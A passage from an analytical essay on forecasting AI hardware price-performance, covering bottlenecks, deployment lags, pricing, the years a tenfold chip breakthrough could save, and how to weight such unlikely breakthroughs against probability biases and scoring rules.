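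With 400 users, those times are 600 and 1,069 milliseconds, so infinitely fast memory would speed up the rack by a factor of 1.8. With 869 users, the two times are equal, and improving only one would not help. With 2,000 users, faster memory would not help, but faster calculation could speed up the rack by a factor of up to 1.6. The value of improving a component therefore depends on how many users the rack is serving. These times are theoretical. In the real tests that Epoch AI compared with its model, the chips reached about 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

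Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory but no extra calculating speed, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing. It runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, so a forecaster who tracked only FLOP/s would have missed the improvement.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate a component's effect, because it assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. On paper, Nvidia's GB300 should offer at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar of the GB200. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured 2.31 times at the best setting. The newer rack had enough extra memory to spread the model across its chips in a more efficient arrangement, which did not fit in the older rack's memory. When a component removes an obstacle like this, only a test of the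 whole system can measure its effect.

The size of a gain still depends heavily on the test. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's own measurements on AI coding agents, its new Rubin system delivered up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 and produced tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 on the industry benchmark MLPerf. The two tests measure different things, but if we took each result as a gain in price-performance, the coding-agent result would equal ten years of progress at the working trend and the MLPerf result would equal two. Until tests cover more kinds of work, the lower figure is the safer guide to what an average dollar buys.

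### Waiting for factories, software and old chips

A new component also takes time to reach data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, substantially upgrading a chip factory about two years, and building a new leading-edge factory four to five years. Suppliers earlier in the supply chain can also cause delays. Makers of substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of its package, need about two and a half years to expand, according to JPMorgan research that 龙 describes in *摩根大通：“开源冲击”、“AI安全”都不是问题，未来两年资本开支仍有空间，半导体设备将成“新瓶颈”*. The bank expects chip-making equipment to become the tightest constraint from about 2027.

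Software work can add from two months, as with OpenAI's Jalapeño, to a year and a half, the time outside testers needed on Groq's racks. Some of this work can overlap, and a determined company can move fast, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Even so, a device that needs its own factory would probably take five years or more to go from a working prototype to a large training run.

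If a breakthrough needs L years to have its effect, it has to happen at least L years before the forecast date. With a hazard rate of h and a window of n years, the formula for the probability becomes:

**probability = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᴸ**

If a breakthrough takes five years to affect AI progress, only breakthroughs in the first half of a ten-year window can affect progress within it. At a 1% chance of a breakthrough each year, this lag lowers the probability of at least one such breakthrough from 9.6% to 4.9%.

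The forecaster should subtract only the delay that comes after the event the hazard rate describes. The working rate of 1% counts a leap only once the average dollar spent on chips buys ten times as much computation as expected, and most of the delay has passed by then. The running question is about how much computation a dollar buys, so there is no delay left to subtract. For a forecast of AI capabilities at the end of 2036, subtracting two more years for installing the chips and training models on them would lower the probability to 7.7%. The full five-year delay should be subtracted only if the hazard rate describes working prototypes.

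Old chips also dilute the gain. Suppose that total computing capacity would normally grow by a factor of g a year, and that from now on every dollar buys J times as much as it otherwise would. After t years, ordinary purchases would have added gᵗ − 1 to a starting stock of 1. The better hardware adds J times that amount, so total capacity exceeds its normal path by a factor of:

**J − (J − 1) ÷ gᵗ**

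The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, a tenfold breakthrough would raise total capacity to 7 times what it would otherwise have been after one year, and 9 times after two. The effect would take longer in a slower market. Europe 2031 forecasts that capacity in gigawatts will be growing only 1.25 times a year by 2031. If chips also became 1.4 times as efficient each year, computing capacity would grow 1.75 times a year, and the tenfold breakthrough would multiply it by 4.9 after one year and 7.1 after two. At the same rate of growth, the 2.5-fold gain in the example would have multiplied it by 1.6 and 2.0. A developer that puts all its new chips in one cluster could get the full gain for its training runs sooner.

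### Who keeps the saving

Suppose the maker of the new component has no close rival and raises the price of a complete system by 25%. Buyers then get only 2.0 times as much computing per dollar, although the system is 2.5 times as good. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, so such a price rise is easy to imagine.

AI companies may keep a further share. According to 龙, several reports put the gross margin on running AI models at 60% to 80%, so providing the service costs 20% to 40% of the price. Even if chips made up that entire cost and became ten times cheaper, a company that kept the same profit per token would lower its prices by only 18% to 36%.

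Competition can lower prices without any new technology, so a forecaster who looks only at falling prices could mistake a price war for a hardware breakthrough. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how much of the fall came from competition by comparing companies' private models with models that anyone can run, which sell at thinner margins. After removing the effects of competition and hardware gains, they attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms.

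Cheaper computing may also lead people to buy more of it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy and leaves total spending unchanged. If it is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. If it is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much.

Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI, but demand seems strong. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance fell. Both findings suggest users would take up extra computing, but models improved at the same time, so neither isolates the effect of price.

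In the short run, supply may matter more than demand. Europe 2031 describes chip producers as already working near full capacity. If so, an invention that gets more calculations out of each silicon wafer or memory stack would add computing power at once, while one that only lowers production costs would add little until factories expanded.

### Turning the gain into years

The formula that measures discontinuities in years also works here. If compute grows by a factor of g a year, a gain of J is worth:

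**years saved = log J ÷ log g**

For hardware prices alone, g is the working trend of 1.4, but for AI progress g should be the growth of all the compute developers use, including growth from larger budgets. The table applies the formula to a tenfold breakthrough and to the twofold gain that reaches buyers in the example. In every row after the first two, g is a forecast of spending growth multiplied by 1.4 for price-performance.

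| Growth of compute | Factor a year | Years saved by a twofold gain | Years saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute at its current rate | 5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| At the recent rate for newly sold chips | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Spending grows 19% a year | 1.67 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Spending falls 10% a year | 1.26 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

A tenfold breakthrough thus saves almost five times as many years if spending stops growing, because developers would otherwise have to wait much longer for the same amount of compute.

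How much time a breakthrough saves depends on how fast compute is growing around the time when AI would otherwise reach the milestone. Suppose that training compute grows 5 times a year until the end of 2028 and 1.4 times a year afterwards. A system that needs 20 times the compute of late 2026 would arrive before the slowdown, so a tenfold breakthrough in late 2026 would bring it forward by only 1.4 years. A system that needs 1,000 times as much would arrive around the end of 2039 without the breakthrough and in early 2033 with it, a gain of nearly seven years even though the breakthrough came during the boom.

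### When spending growth might slow

Analysts broadly expect spending to keep rising in 2027, but they disagree about how much. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to raise capital spending by 60%, after an increase of 106% in 2026. Goldman Sachs expects a 50% increase for the largest AI companies, and the research firm Entext expects about 25%.

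The forecasts for 2028 are much lower. JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to be nearly flat by the beginning of that year, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow 12%, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%, according to 文 (2026), *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. UBS expected 6% growth, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus of about $1 trillion in 2026 and roughly $2 trillion in 2030, which works out to the 19% annual growth used in the table.

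These forecasts could easily be too low. TrendForce had already raised its figure for 2027 from 50%, and the 2028 forecasts depend more on investor sentiment than on any physical limit. But growth may also slow as projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, so investors wait longer to learn whether the last round paid off. On this estimate, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

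Growth in training compute need not slow as soon as growth in spending does. Developers can devote a larger share of their chips to training, and Epoch AI thought this could sustain growth of 5 times a year for another year or two. Its November 2026 dashboard describes current trends as likely to continue through 2030. Even if spending were flat, developers would keep adding new chips to their existing stock. A reasonable forecast is therefore that growth in training compute slows markedly between 2028 and 2031, to between 1.4 and 2.5 times a year. A tenfold breakthrough in the 2030s would then equal between 2.5 and 6.8 years of compute growth.

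A slowdown could also affect hardware progress. Chipmakers fund research from their sales, so if sales stopped growing, price-performance might grow more slowly than 1.4 times a year. Each breakthrough would then be more valuable, but chipmakers would have less money to look for one.

### From compute to capability

The years-saved formula leaves out algorithms. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year regardless of hardware, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.2 each year when spending is flat. A tenfold hardware gain then saves 1.6 years instead of 6.8. The 6.8-year figure is right if algorithmic progress depends on compute and slows down with it.

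Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on effective compute. The quality of algorithms (A) improves through experiments, which use compute (E) separate from that used for training:

**yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

The symbol β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. With human researchers added to the model, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%.

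The model fits the past almost by construction, since both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained by much the same methods, so comparing them shows how compute affects the time horizon when algorithms stay fixed. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. With separate starting levels for each family and benchmark, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data.

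However, the study has only 30 data points, it infers most time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

The study then applied OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks coming seven years late instead of two. Harder tasks are delayed longer because AI would reach them after the slowdown. For the same reason, a breakthrough would help most with those tasks.

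### Would a sudden gain work the same way?

Comparing models within a family gives good evidence of the immediate effect of a jump in compute. The largest Llama model used the same methods as the smallest, with about fifty times as much compute. The measured slope of 0.454 implies that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. At the historical pace of one doubling every seven months, that is a little under eleven months of progress.

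The rest of the gain has to come from better algorithms, and the evidence for that part is weaker. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If only experiments matter, a tenfold gain in compute eventually multiplies the time horizon by 7.7, equal to about 21 months of progress. If researchers' work matters too, in the proportions the study uses, the eventual multiple is only about 3.9, or 14 months, because a chip breakthrough doesn't supply more researchers. For the twofold gain in the running example, the time horizon rises by a factor of 1.4 at first and at most 1.8 later.

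Algorithms would also need time to catch up. The study ignores this delay because its half-life is only months while compute grows quickly. But in the study's equation, algorithms catch up at a speed proportional to the growth rate of compute. If growth fell from nearly 4 times a year, the rate implied by the study's figures, to 1.4 times, catching up would take about four times as long. A shortage of data could also limit the gains from a sudden jump. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that developers will run out of natural text around the end of the decade, so they might be unable to make full use of ten times the compute straight away.

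A more basic objection is to the model's assumption that software can't progress rapidly without growth in compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance it can. If so, algorithms could improve so fast that even a tenfold hardware gain would save only months. The years saved are best treated as a range, from the low figure if algorithmic progress is independent of compute to the high figure if it depends fully on compute.

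### Gains in training and gains in running models

All of this assumes that the new hardware can train models. Much of the specialised hardware now on sale, such as Groq's, is for running finished models, so improving it helps training only indirectly. Suppose a developer spends 40% of its computing budget on running models. (OpenAI's share was probably below half in 2024, since *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of its compute went to neither running models nor training runs.) If running them became ten times cheaper, the developer could serve the same users with 4% of the budget and raise the share for training and research from 60% to 96%. That 1.6-fold gain is equal to three or four months of growth at the current rate. But demand for tokens is growing so fast that the developer might well spend the saving on serving more users instead.

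Lower running costs can also improve results directly, because a model can use more computation on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that rising spending on this computation accounts for about half of recent progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but a much smaller share of progress in mathematics and software engineering.

Training can also involve running the model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and chips built to run models could do the generating. If generation made up half the cost of training and became ten times cheaper, the total cost of training would fall by a factor of about 1.8, by Amdahl's law.

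## Setting the weight: a low probability compared with none

A tenfold hardware breakthrough will probably not happen by 2036, but if it did, it could bring AI forward by a few months to almost seven years. A forecaster can leave it out, widen the error bars, give it an explicit probability, or describe it in a separate scenario without a probability. How much the choice matters depends on how wide the error bars already are and on what the forecast is for.

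The examples here use a 5% chance that, by the end of 2036, the average dollar buys ten times as much AI computing as it otherwise would. This follows from a 1% chance each year of a working prototype and a five-year wait before the hardware reaches buyers. It falls between the 3% and 9.6% that follow from a 0.3% and a 1% chance each year of a leap reaching buyers.

### What a 5% chance does to the forecast

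A mixture forecast averages the trend forecast with a second forecast in which the breakthrough has happened. If the breakthrough multiplies whatever ordinary progress delivers by ten, the second forecast has the same shape as the first but a median of 290 times instead of 29. With w as the probability of a breakthrough, the chance that the gain exceeds some value x is:

**P(gain > x) = (1 − w) × P₀(gain > x) + w × P₀(gain > x ÷ 10)**

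Here P₀ is the probability under the trend forecast alone. The last term uses x ÷ 10 because the breakthrough supplies a factor of ten and ordinary progress has to supply only the rest.

The basic 90% interval for 2036, which comes from past forecast errors, runs from 3 to 290 times. It implies a 5% chance that ordinary progress reaches 290 times and a 50% chance that it reaches 29 times. The mixture's chance of reaching 290 times is therefore 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 7%. The mixture raises the top of the interval from 290 to about 410 times.

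The median rises by only 8%, from 29 to 31 times, because moving 5% of the probability upwards hardly shifts the halfway point. The mean rises by 45%, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. For a lognormal forecast with the same standard error of 1.28 in logs, that is an increase from 66 to 95 times. (The calculation needs a lognormal because the Student's t distribution used for the interval has such fat tails that the gain has no finite mean.)

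The mean also depends heavily on the assumed size of the breakthrough. If it were a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the mean would be almost six times the trend forecast's, while the median would rise by 9% instead of 8%. A forecaster who reports only a mean may be giving little more than a guess about the size of an unlikely event. The median and the chance of passing a stated level are more informative.

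### Counting breakthroughs twice

How much the 5% probability matters depends on the width of the trend forecast's error bars. The table adds the same breakthrough to four versions of that forecast, all with a median of 29 times.

| Error bars of the trend forecast | 90% interval | Chance of 290 times or more, trend alone | With a 5% chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lognormal (standard deviation 0.4 in logs) | 15 to 56 | 4 in a billion | 2.5% |
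| Medium lognormal (standard deviation 0.8) | 8 to 108 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Past forecast errors, basic calculation | 3 to 290 | 5% | 7% |
| Past forecast errors, with autocorrelation | 1.3 to 630 | 10% | 12% |

The breakthrough adds between 2 and 2.5 percentage points to the probability of a tenfold surprise in every row. That multiplies the probability by about six million with the narrow band, but by less than 1.5 with error bars from past forecasts. Allowing explicitly for breakthroughs therefore matters most for forecasters whose error bars are too narrow.

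Forecasters often build error bars from a model's residuals, the distances between past data and the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found such error bars too tight. They base their own on hindcasts, whose errors already include past changes of pace.

For the same reason, adding the full 5% to their error bars counts some breakthroughs twice. Suppose we could remove the effect of past leaps from the cost records, and this lowered the yearly volatility from 0.3 to 0.24. The trend forecast alone would then give about a 2% chance of 290 times or more. Adding the 5% chance of a breakthrough as a separate term would raise this to 4.7%, almost the same as the figure we started with, because the original error bars already included the effect of past leaps.

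A small separate term is still defensible, because the cost records may miss the gains from replacing one technology with another. A forecaster who thinks the records reflect about half of all breakthroughs could add a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, which would put the probability of a tenfold surprise at about 6%. The dispute about double counting concerns two percentage points, which is small compared with the error bars, so a better estimate of the volatility would matter more.

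### Leaving breakthroughs out or widening the error bars

A forecaster looking only three years ahead can leave out a replacement for silicon and lose almost no accuracy, because none is likely to reach the average buyer by the end of 2029. Leaving it out also works when the decision depends on the median forecast, or when the error bars already reflect past leaps in hardware. It doesn't work when the error bars are narrow and the decision depends on rare outcomes.

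Wider error bars suit a forecaster who expects surprises but can't say what they will be. They allow for bad surprises too, such as a war over Taiwan, and they correct for the common human tendency to set ranges too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people are asked for bounds that should contain the true value 98% of the time, they miss it in 20% to 50% of cases instead of 2%. Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none did.

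But widening can add probability where the forecaster doesn't want it. To match the 2.5% in the first row of the table, the narrow band's standard deviation would have to rise from 0.4 to about 1.18. The chance of a gain between two and five times the trend would then be 19%, compared with 4% in the mixture. That is too high for a forecaster who thinks hardware will either stay close to its trend or leap far above it. Widening an interval evenly also makes very slow progress more likely. If we widened the basic interval enough to give a 7% chance of a tenfold surprise, the chance that a dollar buys less computing in 2036 than in 2026 would rise from about 1% to 2%.

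Error bars are also hard to revise when news arrives. If an independent test shows that a photonic chip cuts the cost of AI computing tenfold, a forecaster who gave breakthroughs an explicit probability can raise it. A forecaster who only widened the interval has no clear way to adjust it, because they have no record of how much of the width was for new hardware.

Using an explicit probability requires the forecaster to guess both the chance of a breakthrough and the size of the gain, and it makes double counting more likely. It is most useful when the forecaster has particular technologies to watch and expects to update the forecast.

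### Wild cards without probabilities

People who work in futures studies, the field that helps organisations prepare for possible futures, often describe surprises, which they call wild cards, in detail without estimating how likely they are. *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from the book *Out of the Blue*, defines them as events of low probability and extremely high impact that are global in scope, potentially disruptive, fast-moving and beyond the control of any single institution. A tenfold gain in AI chips would meet most of these conditions but perhaps not the last, because the company that owned the invention could decide how fast to sell it and at what price.

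These scenarios have a different purpose from a forecast. The Joint Research Centre's *Foresight menu*, a guide for policymakers from the European Commission's research service, says foresight aims to generate a wide variety of views of the future, not to predict it. *Playing the Wild Card* recommends adding wild cards to an existing set of scenarios to understand those scenarios better, not to replace them. *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) treats wild cards as possible turning points in a trend and proposes a management system that begins with watching for weak signals, or early hints of change.

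A planner could apply this method to AI hardware by imagining that the price of computing falls tenfold between 2032 and 2034, then asking who would be left with data centres full of outdated chips and which regulations assume that only a few companies can afford a large training run. Some precautions will be cheap enough to be worth taking at almost any probability, and for those the planner does not need to settle whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

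The method fails when precautions cost money and compete for a limited budget. A planner with ten scenarios and a budget for three has to decide which are more likely, and will do so by intuition if nobody has written down a number. Dismissing every scenario as too unlikely to plan for doesn't work either, because if ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%.

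People can also call a change a wild card because they weren't paying attention to it. In *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, Hiltunen (2006) classified changes by how quickly they happen and found that many examples in the literature don't meet the usual definition of a wild card as a surprising event with significant consequences. The move of AI research to graphics chips is a good example of a gradual change that people missed. A forecaster could have predicted it from published results without making any allowance for unforeseeable events.

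### Why zero differs from a small number

If a forecaster gives an event zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the weight of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested leaving about a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise even astronauts returning with samples could not change his mind.

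Very small probabilities are nearly as hard to revise. Suppose an independent test of a new chip multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by 50, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who started at 1% should now put the chance at 34%. One who started at 0.1% should rise to 5%, and one who started at one in a million to only 0.005%. The last forecaster would need four independent results of that strength before thinking the breakthrough more likely than not.

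A forecast can leave out breakthroughs and still give them some probability. The basic interval allows a 5% chance of a tenfold surprise from any cause, while the narrow band allows four chances in a billion, which is effectively zero.

Scoring rules turn these differences into penalties. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the probability they believe.

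| Forecast | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.051 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can use these penalties to find when 5% is a better forecast than 0.1%. Under the log score, the higher forecast lowers the penalty by 3.91 points if the breakthrough happens and raises it by 0.050 if it doesn't. The two forecasts do equally well when 3.91 × p = 0.050 × (1 − p), where p is the true probability, which gives p = 1.3%. The expected Brier penalty grows with the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, so its break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts, at about 2.6%.

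The average technology's hazard rate of 0.1% a year implies a ten-year probability of 1%, which is below both thresholds. The 5% forecast is therefore better only if breakthroughs are more likely in AI hardware than in the average technology. A rate of 0.3% a year, or 3% over ten years, is enough under either rule.

It takes many forecasts to show whether 5% or 0.1% is the better estimate. If 20 independent events each have a true probability of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1% every time would then have a better record than one who said 5%. But people who make extreme forecasts are usually less reliable than they think. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, answers given at odds of 1,000 to 1 were right only 81% of the time, and answers given at odds of a million to one or more were right 90%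 of the time.

The log score also shows how narrow error bars can hurt a forecast. For a quantity such as price-performance, the score depends on the probability density the forecast gave to the actual result. If the gain turns out to be 290 times, including the 5% chance of a breakthrough improves the score by 13.6 points with the narrow band but by only 0.17 with the basic interval. If the gain is exactly on trend, including the breakthrough worsens the score by about 0.05 points with the narrow band and 0.04 with the basic interval.

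### One decision that depends on the tail and one that doesn't

Suppose a hospital group expects to do the same AI work in 2036 as it does now, and the hardware costs $29 million today. At the working trend, it will cost $1 million in 2036. Including a 5% chance of a tenfold breakthrough lowers the median cost to about $930,000. The expected cost falls by 4.5%, because 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955. A breakthrough can save at most the money the group was going to spend, so the possibility changes the expected cost much less than the expected gain. The effect is too small to justify changing a ten-year budget, especially when the cost could easily be several times higher or lower depending on ordinary progress.

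Suppose a government exempts AI systems from its safety rules if they use less than a certain amount of compute, because it assumes only a few large companies can afford more. Officials think the exemption would become dangerous if a dollar bought 290 times as much compute, and that its failure would cost the public $1 billion. They could spend $20 million now to prepare a replacement rule that would prevent the whole loss. This is worth the money if the chance of failure is above 2%.

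With the narrow band and no chance of a breakthrough, the expected loss is about $4, so the officials would do nothing. A 5% chance of a breakthrough raises it to $25 million, and they should prepare. With the basic interval, the expected loss is $50 million without that chance and about $72 million with it, so they should prepare either way. The decision depends on the tail under both intervals, but including the 5% chance changes it only under the narrow band.

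### Forgetting what is not on the list

Most forecasters will have to set the probability partly by judgement, and two well-studied biases affect that judgement in opposite ways. People underweight possibilities that nobody has listed and overweight those described in detail.

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named causes, such as a weak battery, and a branch for all other problems. Some participants saw a version without three of the named causes. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" problems. In the shorter diagram, "other" also had to cover the three missing causes, so the second group's figure should have been 46.8%, but it was only twice the first group's. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost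 as badly as students.

In a follow-up described by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw the shorter diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. A forecaster who reviews photonic, analog and superconducting chips and finds problems with each could similarly conclude that no breakthrough is coming, and forget that the next breakthrough may not be on the list. The earlier example of updating on an announcement had this fault, because it divided a 9.6% chance equally among ten known candidates and left nothing for unlisted technologies. If unlisted technologies are given a third of the total, each known candidate starts at about 0.65% instead of 1%. The successful test that raised a candidate's probability to 34% would then raise it only to 25%.

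### Inflating what someone has described

The opposite bias appears when forecasters go into detail. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. Breaking an event into named parts ("unpacking" it) makes people judge it more likely, and unpacking the alternatives makes them judge it less likely.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and assigned 50% to "none of the above". The other half were given three more diagnoses by name. They assigned a total of 69% to those three and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The probability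 of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

The errors can be larger when people consider each possibility separately. In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, professional auditors likewise judged an explanation more than twice as likely when it was split into four that were together equivalent to it.

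A forecaster who assesses hardware candidates one at a time is therefore likely to overestimate the chance that at least one succeeds. Giving each of ten independent technologies a seemingly cautious 2% chance implies an overall chance of 18%, almost four times the 5% used here.

Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but people often judge that they are, especially when the two make a good story. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put questions to 115 participants at an international forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension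 alone and 0.47% for both events.

A hardware scenario can mislead in the same way. "A photonic start-up solves its memory problem in 2030, a major chipmaker licenses the design, and computing prices fall tenfold by 2036" sounds more convincing than "computing prices fall tenfold by 2036", but it must be less likely. Tversky and Kahneman also note that relying on scenarios biases people towards outcomes that require a series of likely steps. If five independent steps each have a 70% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 17%. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability.

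News coverage probably adds to the problem. Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between people's estimates of deaths from a cause and the number of deaths from it that two newspapers reported, though they note that public opinion may also influence the newspapers. Announcements of revolutionary chips get much more attention than the same companies' later delays.

These studies suggest that the forecaster should set a total probability from the base rate before reading about any candidate, then divide it among the candidates and a category for everything else. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described in similar detail, so the catch-all category should include specific examples, such as new uses for existing chips or new arrangements of ordinary transistors. If later judgements about the candidates add up to more than the original total, the forecaster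 should either scale them down or name the evidence that justifies a higher total.

Asking about frequencies also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. A forecaster could ask in how many of 100 comparable decades computing prices would have fallen ten times further than the trend predicted.

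### When the method itself is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the method behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the full probability of an event as a sum:

**P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe in that case, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would barely change a calculated probability of 10%.

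One chance in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses involve a dosing error. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven had about 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had run for five years: the argument hadn't accounted for the fact that nobody could exist to observe a destroyed planet. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimated risk, so a flawed argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

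Ord and colleagues look for errors in the theory, the model and the calculations, any of which can affect a hardware forecast. The theory might be that costs follow a random walk with a steady drift. The model includes the choice of chips, years and volatility. The faulty assumption in the 2005 clock-speed roadmap was an error in the model. The calculations include the data, such as the outdated price table that misled many superforecasters.

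The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders we have very little idea what it is. Hardware forecasters can use the record of past forecasts, which suggests about a 5% chance of a tenfold surprise. Someone who prefers the narrow band but thinks it has a one in ten chance of being wrong should put the probability of a tenfold surprise at about 0.5%, rather than four in a billion. If the chance that the band is wrong is one in two, the probability is 2.5%.

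That is the same 2.5% a forecaster gets by adding a 5% chance of a breakthrough to the narrow band. The two corrections overlap because an unexpected breakthrough is one way the narrow band could be wrong, so applying both in full would be another form of double counting.

Ord and colleagues agree that with most estimates, an error in the method could just as well mean that the true probability is lower. But when the calculated figure is close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. They answer the complaint that no argument is completely safe from error by pointing out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. This is a good reason to compare the random walk with the longer history of computing.

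### The objection that the numbers are invented

No one has observed enough hardware breakthroughs to measure a 5% probability of one. A sceptic could reasonably say that a forecaster who writes down such a number is making ignorance look scientific, and should just extend the trend.

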